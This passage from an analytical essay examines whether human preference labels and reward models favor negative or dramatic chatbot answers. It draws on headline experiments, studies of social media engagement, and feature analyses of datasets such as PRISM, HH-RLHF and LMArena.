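The rows from the two studies are not strictly comparable, because Robertson and colleagues estimated the effect of a single extra word, while Rasmussen and colleagues estimated the effect of a type of language. Rasmussen and colleagues used 43,932 headlines, about a fifth fewer than Robertson and colleagues. If they had dropped the faulty tests, we would expect roughly that reduction, but it could have other causes.

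If these figures are right, Upworthy's readers were drawn less to bad news than to conflict and blame, which are elements of drama. The finding would then apply less to chatbot answers on topics with no out-group to attack, such as leftover rice, than to answers about immigration or a strike.

### Other news sites

These analyses all use data from one website, with the same editors and much the same readers, so their agreement does not show that people elsewhere behave the same way. Robertson is also an author of the study by Rasmussen and colleagues. Gligorić and colleagues say their findings on emotion are consistent with earlier work by Nick Hagar and colleagues on tests that other publishers ran through Chartbeat, an analytics company.

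By contrast, *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* examined a much larger set of more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms and found no average effect of negative language. The effect varied widely, with negative wording helping on some sites and hurting on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the sites explained the variation.

The researchers then ran five experiments with 8,369 people to find out why. They asked some participants to imagine wanting trustworthy news and others to imagine wanting entertainment, and participants said how likely they were to read the articles behind various headlines. Those who wanted trustworthy news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and it made them less interested, even when the topic was important to society. For those who wanted entertainment, the same language could make a headline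 more appealing. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* concludes that sites differ because they attract readers with different goals.

This explanation would fit Upworthy, whose headlines promised an emotional experience more than a reliable report. It is based on what people said they would read rather than what they clicked, so it is less certain than the finding that the average effect was zero. Even without the explanation, that finding means that the 2.3% describes Upworthy between 2013 and 2015, and that someone who picked a news site at random could not predict whether negative headlines would do better there.

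### Sharing and reacting

The largest effects come from studies of sharing. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, collected 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*, and counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them. After adjusting for characteristics of the articles, they estimated that users shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as others. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter. Articles about sport showed no consistent pattern. As with the headlines, negativity increased sharing more for political articles about opponents than for those about the reader's own side.

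The 91% increase isn't directly comparable to the 2.3% increase, because Watson and colleagues compared different stories, while Upworthy's tests changed the headline on the same story. Bad news is often important, and people may share a report of a war or an epidemic because their friends need to know about it. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that the researchers measured, so the 91% figure doesn't show the effect of writing about the same event more negatively. That effect is the relevant one for a chatbot whose topic is already set.

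*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) found the opposite in about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in the United States and five European countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions, such as likes, and about 13% fewer comments than other posts. The number of shares did not differ reliably. Among posts about political news, negative ones received 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments.

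These two studies may both be correct. Watson and colleagues counted posts that users wrote themselves, and identified negative articles with a word list. Talaga and colleagues counted responses to news organizations' posts, and trained a language model to classify the posts. Someone can share an alarming article without wanting to "like" it. Earlier results are also mixed. Watson and colleagues mention a study in which negativity increased the sharing of political news from Mexican sites, and others in which positive articles did better, among Dutch news stories and on the *New York Times* list of most-emailed articles.

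Part of the disagreement may come from treating negativity and emotion as the same thing. In *Affective framing of environmental news headlines influences engagement, donations, and memory*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) rewrote environmental headlines to emphasize either a crisis or an action people were taking to address a problem. According to a summary of the project, *News engagement*, both versions increased engagement compared with the original headlines, and positive and negative emotions were both associated with stronger intentions to read and share. If only the crisis headlines had been compared with the originals, the increase would have been attributed to negativity, even though hopeful headlines also produced it.

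### Bodies, individuals and averages

Some of the evidence for a universal taste for bad news comes from bodily reactions rather than choices. In a study published in 2019, the political scientist Stuart Soroka and colleagues compared people's bodily reactions to news in different countries. Talaga and colleagues cite it as showing that negative news activates audiences similarly across cultures. This supports the idea that people notice bad news wherever they live, but reacting strongly to bad news does not imply wanting more of it.

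An average can also hide differences between individuals. Watson and colleagues mention that people further to the right politically report stronger reactions to negative things, although researchers dispute whether their bodies also react more strongly. The Upworthy records contain only the total number of clicks on each headline, so they can't show whether readers differed. An average gain of 2.3% could mean that every reader was slightly more likely to click, or that people who accounted for a tenth of the clicks were 23% more likely to click and everyone else was no more likely to.

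If the taste for negativity is weak but universal, any group of raters a developer hires will have it. If it is strong but confined to a minority, a small group, like the 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, might include several people who have it or none.

The argument's first premise, that people favor negative and dramatic content, is therefore too broad. The experiments support a small average effect of negative wording on clicks at Upworthy, which researchers have reproduced several times from the same records, and a larger effect when the negativity is about an out-group. They do not show that people generally prefer negative headlines across news sites. For fear, the emotion closest to alarm, the estimated effect at Upworthy is slightly below zero.

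## Whether a click shows what a rater would approve

The headline experiments measured clicks, so they support the argument about reward models only if whatever draws a click also wins a rater's comparison between two finished answers. Someone who sees the headline "leftover rice can poison you" may click to find out whether it is true. A rater comparing two answers about rice can read both in full and see that a frightening opening in one of them leads to ordinary advice about the fridge.

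### What each signal records

Developers can train on several kinds of signal, which differ in more than timing.

| Signal | What the person has seen | Question the person answers | Time for it | What the person gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A headline or preview | Do I want to see more? | A moment | The article |
| Share | Sometimes only the headline | Do I want others to see this? | A moment | Other people's approval, or the chance to warn them |
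| Upvote or like | Usually the whole post | Do I agree, or want this to spread? | A moment | A small say in what others see |
| Thumbs-up for a chatbot | One whole answer | Was this any good? | As long as the user likes | Very little |
| Paid comparison | Two or more whole answers | Which is better under the guidelines? | As long as the pay and workload allow | Wages |

The guidelines could lead a rater to either favor or penalize alarming answers. Lambert says that developers and the vendors who supply raters agree on detailed written instructions, which outsiders don't usually see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, which contain pages of advice on judging whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater focused on truthfulness might mark down an exaggerated warning about rice, while one focused on harm might reward it. Lambert lists it as an open question whether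 raters follow such instructions or their own values.

A thumbs-up has a different weakness. The user sees only one answer, so the rating doesn't show whether they would have preferred a calmer version. ChatGPT has also shown some users two answers side by side. Those users make a real comparison, and they wanted the answer themselves, but they don't have a rater's training or instructions.

People judge the same text differently depending on what they are asked. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) ran a survey experiment with 1,015 people about true and false news headlines. Participants rated the true headlines as much more accurate than the false ones, but their willingness to share headlines did not match those ratings. A rater instructed to assess accuracy is doing something closer to judging whether a headline is accurate than to deciding whether to share it.

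Shares also come disproportionately from people whose tastes differ from most people's. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and that this mattered far more than emotional language. But Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, argue that widely shared content is often not widely liked. According to research they review, most people disapprove of divisive tweets, but the tweets are approved of by the small group who often interact with politicians online and so do most of the sharing of political posts. Hostile tweets also get fewer likes per retweet than other tweets, and a low ratio of likes to retweets tends to go with disapproval from human judges.

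Some attention signals are closer to approval than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that Americans on X said they held with the values expressed in the posts they responded to. For likes and reposts, the average correlation was between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, it was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. These figures are rough, since they come from 961 responses by 149 people, and they concern values such as tradition and caring rather than negativity. Still, they suggest that training on likes would produce a different model from training on replies. X's ranking software gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

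### When more use means less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how people can consume a lot of something they don't want. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would like the host to take it away.

In their model, each person has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which considers whether the time is well spent. After each item on a platform, such as a post or a video, there is a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, and the person then goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If the impulsive self isn't hooked, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each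 item with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and W is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. This gives

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the period of use that the reflective self wants. The part with p covers any use beyond that, when the person gains nothing from each item and loses W. If the expected value is negative, the reflective self avoids the platform.

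If W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and nothing is moreish, the person looks at five items on an average visit and gains 2.5. The platform then changes what it shows.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
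| Still more moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes each lengthen the visit from five items to six, but one makes the person better off and the other worse off. A platform that records only visit length can't tell them apart, even if its operators sincerely want to please users. As the content becomes harder to stop consuming, visits get longer until the person suddenly quits the platform.

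Moreish content isn't always bad, because what hooks the impulsive self may also please the reflective one. Suppose each 0.1 increase in p also raises v by 0.1. The value of a visit then rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0 at p = 0.55, and falls after that. But a platform that maximizes the length of visits will push p to about 0.87, where people look at nearly 12 items and gain nothing overall.

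Drama in a chatbot's answers could likewise keep people in conversations they later regret. Rater approval depends more on reflection, since a rater's job is to judge the answers, not to decide whether to keep reading. This is a reason to expect less drama from a model trained on raters' comparisons than from one trained on conversation length.

However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, while many economists trust what people do more than what they say. Rathje and Van Bavel reply that 70% of smokers say they would like to quit, and that their smoking is evidence of addiction, not a hidden preference for cigarettes. The comparison is strongest for habits people struggle to control, and it is less clear that reading one alarming answer about rice is such a habit.

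### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that attention and approval diverge. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting what users would do, such as reply, retweet or linger, so its ranking reflects attention signals. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, to show what people would have seen without the algorithm.

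Participants then read both sets of tweets in random order, without knowing which set each tweet came from. They judged which emotions each author expressed and, for political tweets, whether the author was hostile to the other side.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly half the typical variation among the chronological tweets. Sadness and anxiety were higher by a little over 0.2. Among political tweets alone, anger was higher by 0.75. Hostility toward the reader's political opponents was higher by 0.24, and readers said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about those opponents.

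For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, a signal based on attention favored the algorithm's selection, while one based on approval favored the chronological timeline.

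For other subjects, the results give less reason to expect a conflict. People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but that doesn't show whether they liked or disliked the additional anger. The algorithm may also have picked tweets that were funnier or closer to their interests, and the study can't separate the effect of anger from those of the many other differences between tweets.

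Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked by approval. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the algorithm's. It also had fewer political attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side.

This matters for training on rater approval because Rathje and colleagues found that posts about political opponents are also much more likely than others to be shared. If raters are like these Twitter users, their comparisons would filter out a lot of anger but keep the drama that flatters their own politics. How much of that drama reached the training data would depend on who the raters were and whether they shared the same politics.

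The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They were also choosing what they wanted in their own feeds, which isn't quite the same as judging which of two answers is better. A rater might dislike reading about food poisoning and still think the answer that dwells on it is better.

### What people say they want and what they reward

People seem to know that what holds their attention differs from what they want. For *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2023), Rathje and colleagues surveyed 511 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants thought negative, divisive and morally outraged content was likely to spread widely online but should not. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational content to spread instead. These opinions varied little with participants'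 politics or how much they used social media.

The survey suggests that raters would mark down drama, but people can sincerely favor nuance in general and still choose the less nuanced of two answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined how well people's stated priorities predict their ratings of chatbot answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality and safety. These people then talked to chatbots and rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening message, so Chen and colleagues could compare different answers to the same message.

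For each quality, Chen and colleagues chose a feature of the text that a computer could measure. For safety, they counted phrases expressing caution. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the matching feature. The difference was 0.09 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero. When they instead used other participants' opinions of how factual or safe each model was, the difference rose to 0.93 points, clearly above zero. People's stated values therefore predicted which models they liked, but not which features of the wording they rewarded.

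This makes the survey weaker evidence of how raters label answers. A rater who wants informative answers may reward an alarming one because it seems informative, so asking raters whether they like alarming answers wouldn't show whether they reward them.

The ratings are more useful. Answers one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, and answers one standard deviation more relevant to the question scored 3.69 points higher. Answers with one standard deviation more phrases expressing caution scored 0.05 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. These phrases were also almost unrelated to how safe people thought the chosen answer was.

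### How approval could still follow attention

Raters might still share some of the tastes that show up in clicks, partly because they may be working in a hurry. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of low pay and high volumes throughout the data-labeling industry, and a rater with hundreds of comparisons to make may skim. Milli and colleagues mention a theory that people's biases are more likely to sway their judgment when they think quickly. If so, a hurried rater would judge more like someone scrolling through a feed than a careful rater would.

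Vivid text has an advantage with such a rater. According to Rathje and Van Bavel, people are more likely to notice and remember negative, high-arousal content. Someone who has just read two similar answers about rice may remember only that one mentioned bacteria breeding on the counter, and assume that answer was more informative.

Suppose careful raters choose the alarming answer 45% of the time, because they notice the exaggeration, and hurried raters choose it 60% of the time. If a third of the judgments are hurried, raters choose the alarming answer half the time overall. If half are hurried, they choose it 52.5% of the time. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, with β = 0.1, tuning would then raise the share of alarming answers from 20% to about 40%. If only a fifth of the judgments are hurried, the share would fall to about 10%. These percentages are invented, but they show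 how the amount of rating time a developer pays for could decide whether a chatbot becomes more or less alarming.

An opening warning such as "leftover rice can poison you" may also suggest that the answer's author took the user's safety seriously. It is more assertive than a remark about a small risk, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

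The PRISM ratings are some evidence against this, since cautious phrases barely raised scores. But Chen and colleagues calculated that effect for answers of equal length, and warnings make answers longer. Longer answers scored higher, and participants also found them more factual and informative. An answer that dwells on the bacteria could therefore win because it is longer, even if raters have no taste for alarm. The study also didn't measure alarm, since its "caution phrases" are mostly mild qualifications, quite unlike a frightening description.

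Clicks may plausibly predict what hurried raters approve, but it is doubtful that they predict what careful raters approve. The best evidence against the link concerns political anger, where Twitter users said they did not want what the algorithm had chosen based on their attention. For an unpolitical question such as the one about rice, these studies don't settle whether raters would favor or penalize negativity and drama, and only the labels themselves could show which.

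### Raters under strain

Raters' state of mind could matter as well as their speed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing work shifts raters' preferences in the same direction. More labels would not correct such a shift, as their arithmetic showed. They suggest that workers who also label violent or abusive material may carry the strain into comparing answers, or that the comparisons themselves may involve conversations about suicide, abuse or violence.

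Raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may also judge more alike than strangers would. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together they are only as informative as about 48 independent raters. If each rater chooses once between an alarming and a calm answer, the share choosing the alarming one would typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among such raters.

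The proposal is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and there is little about people who compare chatbots' answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favor answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without reservation and are slow to give practical advice. That is different from favoring alarming answers. With a frightened user, such an answer might echo the fear and add drama, but it might equally be soothing.

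A planned study would give models 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases, and measure how the answers handle emotion. If raters' distress has shaped the labels, the validating style should be strongest in answers about trauma and loneliness and nearly absent from answers to neutral questions. If the developer simply wanted a warm tone, the warmth should be similar across all the prompts. A pilot would compare three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, mainly to check that the measurements work. Even a clear result wouldn't show that the raters' distress was the cause. To show that, researchers would need to track individual raters' choices as their exposure to disturbing material increased, using records that companies keep private, or run controlled experiments on raters.

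## What the preference datasets reward

Several large preference datasets are public, so researchers can check whether raters prefer negative or dramatic answers. They could pick a trait such as alarm and count how often raters choose the more alarming answer, but this would cover only traits the researchers had thought of in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds the traits automatically and applied it to seven datasets.

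Two of the datasets record votes. Visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, vote for the better of two answers. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post when one has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. The other five are HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless chatbots; PRISM, the source of the ratings on caution and length discussed earlier; Community Alignment, in which people chose among four answers from the same model; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University; and the mixture of preference data behind the open model Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because people might choose those answers for their correctness.

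### Finding the traits that win

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Similar texts get similar lists. The method then subtracts one answer's list from the other's to get a list that represents how the two differ. For the two answers about leftover rice, most of that difference would be tone.

Nobody can read such a list directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these lists, a small neural network that learns to approximate each one by combining a few recurring differences, called features. It has 32 features per dataset and uses about four of them for a typical pair. Because there are so few, the features capture differences that appear in many pairs, such as one answer using bullet points and the other paragraphs. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of the trait, negative if answer B does,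 and zero if they don't differ in it.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values of a feature and briefly describes how the answers differ. It does this five times with different examples. To test the descriptions, a smaller language model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits each description better. The researchers keep only the best description, and only if these judgments correlate reliably with the feature's values.

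The last step relates each feature to people's choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

Here σ is the logistic function from the reward model's formula, and b measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The length term keeps a feature from looking popular just because it makes answers longer.

Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often answer A wins when it has more of the trait than when answer B does. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of +10 points means that the answer with more of the trait wins about 55% of the time, the same lean as in the earlier example of raters who favor alarm.

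The first steps, up to the descriptions, identify how paired answers differ, without using people's choices between them. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the traits that predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair were equally calm, the dataset could not show whether raters preferred calm or alarm.

How developers generate a dataset's answers largely determines what it can measure. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four answers after being told to make them reflect diverse values, so they differ more in content and less in style. PRISM is therefore better for studying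 preferences about tone.

The features capture much, but not all, of why people choose one answer over another. They predict choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model trained on the same data scores 0.77. The gap is largest for HH-RLHF, where the features account for only 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The researchers also checked the features against 5,000 explanations that people in Community Alignment had written for their choices. About 60% of these mentioned at least one feature active in that pair of answers, versus 33% for features picked at random.

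### Calm, optimism and emotion

None of the 160 features with reliable descriptions is about alarm or exaggerated danger. The table lists the closest ones and a few about tone more generally.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate, in points | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Optimistic and idealistic, without social critique | +12 | 56% |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 47.5% |
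| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 | 54.5% |
| PRISM | Informational tone without personal opinions | −8 | 46% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 57% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 | 47.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Emotionally charged language about the user's behavior or situation | +2 | 51% |
| Reddit | Cautionary and corrective advice | 0 | 50% |
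| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Serious tone without humor | −12 | 44% |

The clearest evidence against a taste for negativity is the 12-point advantage of optimistic answers in Community Alignment. That advantage is a 56% win rate, or a reward gap of 0.24 in the terms of the earlier example. If a starting model wrote the more critical kind of answer 20% of the time, tuning with β = 0.1 would reduce that share to about 2%, all else being equal.

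But raters may have disliked the critical answers for changing the subject. Answers in the same dataset that emphasized environmental sustainability won only 33% of comparisons. About three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or center, so Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to the environment explains this. They point to examples in which sustainability had little to do with the question. One user wanted ideas for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer began by arguing that sustainability should come first. Answers that gave practical suggestions without turning to ethical or systemic critique won 68% of the time. The preference for optimism could be partly a preference for answers that stay on topic. Even so, a reward model might learn to give criticism lower scores in general, even when the user asks for it.

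PRISM's participants preferred a neutral tone without inflammatory language, which is evidence against a taste for conflict and blame. Similarly, Twitter users did not want the angry political tweets that the site's algorithm had picked for them. In PRISM, answers that asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral won 46% of the time, but those that refused to express an opinion on a controversial topic won only 43%. Participants seem to have wanted answers that engaged with a difficult subject without taking a side too firmly.

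HH-RLHF raters favored a neutral tone, yet slightly disliked answers that avoided emotion and moral judgment. The neutral tone was also free of profanity, so raters may have favored it mainly because they disliked swearing. The emotion they liked may have been warmth, because answers that failed to acknowledge a user's thanks also lost slightly more often than they won. Moral judgment is closer to drama, but a single feature covers both it and emotion, so we can't tell which of them raters rewarded.

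The PKU-SafeRLHF figure is the only one in the table that directly favors emotionally charged language, and it is almost certainly not statistically significant. Only seven of that dataset's 16 features are significant, and ten other features have larger effects than this one and are at least as common. Even if the 2-point effect were real, charged answers would win only 51% of the time.

The remaining rows suggest that alarming answers could win indirectly. LMArena's voters disliked answers full of disclaimers and hypotheticals, and Reddit's voters preferred definite answers by 8 points. Voters might choose the alarming answer about rice because it sounds more definite, even if they have no taste for danger. However, in Community Alignment, answers that depended on the user's circumstances did about as well as others. Uncertain answers also lose in HH-RLHF and PRISM, but the features there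 describe answers that express uncertainty instead of answering the question, and the calm answer about rice does answer it.

These averages could hide a strong taste among a minority of raters. Movva and colleagues checked for this in Community Alignment, the one dataset with enough choices per person, by estimating how much each feature's effect varied between annotators. The effect of focusing on emotions and well-being was among those that varied least. They estimate that, for 95% of annotators, a typical increase in this focus (one standard deviation) would leave an answer's chance of winning between about 46% and 53%. They don't report the corresponding spread for optimistic framing.

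### Criticism on Reddit and elsewhere

Since each dataset has its own autoencoder, a feature in one has no exact counterpart in another. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general traits and had a language model judge which answer in a pair showed more of each trait. They did this for 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets.

One of the traits is a critical stance that emphasizes harms and negative consequences. Reddit's voters preferred it, while the annotators in Community Alignment disliked it. This is the best evidence in the seven datasets that some people reward negative content, though Movva and colleagues describe the trait as the opposite of sycophancy. Many people on Reddit ask strangers for advice, and a comment that stresses what could go wrong may be the most useful reply. The comparison doesn't show whether the harms were real or exaggerated,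 so the voters may have been rewarding either candor or alarm.

The null result for cautionary and corrective advice, also on Reddit, makes the positive result for the critical stance harder to interpret. The two traits overlap, since a warning about harm is usually cautionary, but someone can attack a plan without advising caution or correct a mistake without mentioning harm. The researchers also measured the traits differently. They used a language model to look for the critical stance directly, but an autoencoder found the cautionary feature and GPT-5 then gave it a short name, and such names are only approximate. If the difference is real, Reddit's voters may reward criticism more than caution, but one positive result and one null result are weak evidence for either claim.

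Other traits divide the datasets in a similar way. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, and less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis. PRISM's raters disliked that tone, and this was the largest effect there among the 12 traits. Such a tone is not the same as drama, but a reward model trained on LMArena's votes would be more likely to favor excited prose than one trained on PRISM.

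These datasets may reward different things because voting on a public site and rating for a research project are different tasks, as the comparison of signals showed, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in who wrote the answers. Developers often combine several datasets to train a single model, and Movva and colleagues warn that contradictory preferences might then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. If so, how a reward model scores harsh or excited answers could depend on how much of each dataset its developer included.

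### Joy, love and anger in HH-RLHF

A second study, Oprea and Bâra's *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), used software to classify the emotional tone of answers in HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Joy was the most common tone in both. Chosen answers showed slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger. Being chosen had a correlation of about 0.017 with positive sentiment and about −0.007 with polite phrases, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

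A correlation as small as 0.017 could conceal a substantial preference, because the two answers in a pair often have the same tone. Suppose that every answer is either positive or negative, with half of each overall. A correlation of 0.017 then means that positive answers are 1.7 percentage points more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Only pairs whose answers differ in sentiment contribute to that gap. If a tenth of the pairs differ, the positive answer must be chosen in 58.5% of them. If half differ, it must be chosen in only 51.7%. Oprea and Bâra do not report how many pairs differ, so their figure supports a lean toward positive answers but does not show whether that lean is negligible.

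Their texts average about 950 characters, which is long for a single reply in this dataset, so they may have analyzed whole conversations. If so, the shared text would have diluted any difference in tone, because the two conversations in each pair are identical up to the last answer.

Part of the dislike of anger may be a dislike of abuse. Oprea and Bâra also scored a sample of answers for toxicity, a measure of insulting or offensive language. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, but rejected answers were extremely toxic more often than chosen ones. Giving a reward model each answer's toxicity score along with the text improved its predictions more than giving it information about length, refusals or relevance. Rejecting an insulting answer does not show that a rater dislikes bad news. It also gives little evidence about how raters judge alarming answers that contain no insults, such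 as the one on rice.

One of their examples shows how sentiment can mislead. A user says getting drunk makes them feel much better. The rejected reply is glad the user is enjoying the alcohol and asks how they feel without it. The chosen reply suggests they are drinking to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness instead. It is less cheerful but responds to a possible problem. If raters often make such choices, they reward warranted concern even though the average chosen reply is slightly more positive than the average rejected one.

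Even a weak pattern in this data may matter for training. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF gave higher scores to text with positive sentiment.

### Why the labels don't settle the matter

All of these results are associations. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of their features caused people to choose an answer. For example, a calm answer might win because better models tend to write more calmly. Chen, Chiang and Li raise a similar problem about votes on LMArena in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). Their method adjusts the site's rankings for emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, but they warn that positive answers may also be better in ways they did not measure.

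A reward model can learn an association whether or not it is causal. If calm answers win only because they are usually more accurate, the model may score a calm but inaccurate answer too highly. The association may be enough to predict what a reward model will favor, but we would need to know the cause to predict which of the two answers about rice a rater would choose.

Some labels may not reflect a preference. In *Measuring human preferences in RLHF is a social science problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from labels that record no opinion, a preference the person formed only when asked, or an artifact of how the question was asked. Many raters may have no opinion about a slightly alarming phrase until an interface makes them choose, and their choice could then depend on the order of the answers.

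The method analyzes only the answers, so it can't distinguish the warranted warning about the bleeding mole from the unwarranted one about the freckle. If raters rewarded warranted warnings and rejected unwarranted ones, the dataset could show no average preference about warnings. Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt improved predictions only slightly on average, though the gain was larger for HH-RLHF.

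The most serious gap is that paired answers may rarely differ in alarm or drama. If a developer samples several answers from one well-behaved model, all of them may describe the risk from leftover rice calmly. None of the 160 features describes alarm, which is consistent with this, but the autoencoders may also have been too coarse to find such a feature. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features instead of 32 for Community Alignment, the number of distinct, reliably described features rose from 24 to 72. HH-RLHF yielded a feature for explicit references to physical harm, punishment or death, so its answers differ in at least one kind of negative content. Movva and colleagues do not report whether raters favored such references.

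Even if the pairs differ, a small preference is hard to detect. Suppose one answer is clearly more alarming in 5% of 10,000 pairs. That leaves 500 useful comparisons, and the margin of error on the win rate is about 4.4 points. A true win rate of 55% would barely stand out from an even split, and one of 53% would usually look like chance. Yet in the earlier example, a preference of 53% was enough to make alarming answers much more common after tuning. Existing datasets could therefore contain a preference that matters in training but is too small to detect this way.

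### Changing the labels

Researchers can correct an unwanted preference in the data once they find it. The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which won only about 34.5% of comparisons. Movva and colleagues found that, in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer had usually refused a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe text, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

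The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, from data releases that originally held about 240,000 votes. They trained one reward model on the original labels and others on the altered ones, then tested them all on RewardBench 2, which checks whether reward models score the best answer highest. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 labels swapped. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other skills, such as math and following instructions, did not change detectably.

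The experiment shows that a small number of labels can have a large effect on a reward model, and that researchers can find those labels without reading the whole dataset. It tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot tuned on the corrected scores would write.

A preference for alarm would be harder to correct this way. In the pairs with the strongest refusals, the refusing answer was nearly always better, so the researchers could swap the labels in bulk. But an alarming answer is sometimes right, and swapping every label that favored one would also teach the reward model to give a lower score to the warning about the bleeding mole. Before swapping any labels, someone would have to check each warning against the facts.

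## What trained reward models score highly

The preference datasets may contain too few pairs that compare a calm answer with an alarming one to show how raters judge alarming answers. But anyone can download an open reward model and test whether it scores negative or dramatic wording higher, even in answers no rater has seen.

### One-word answers

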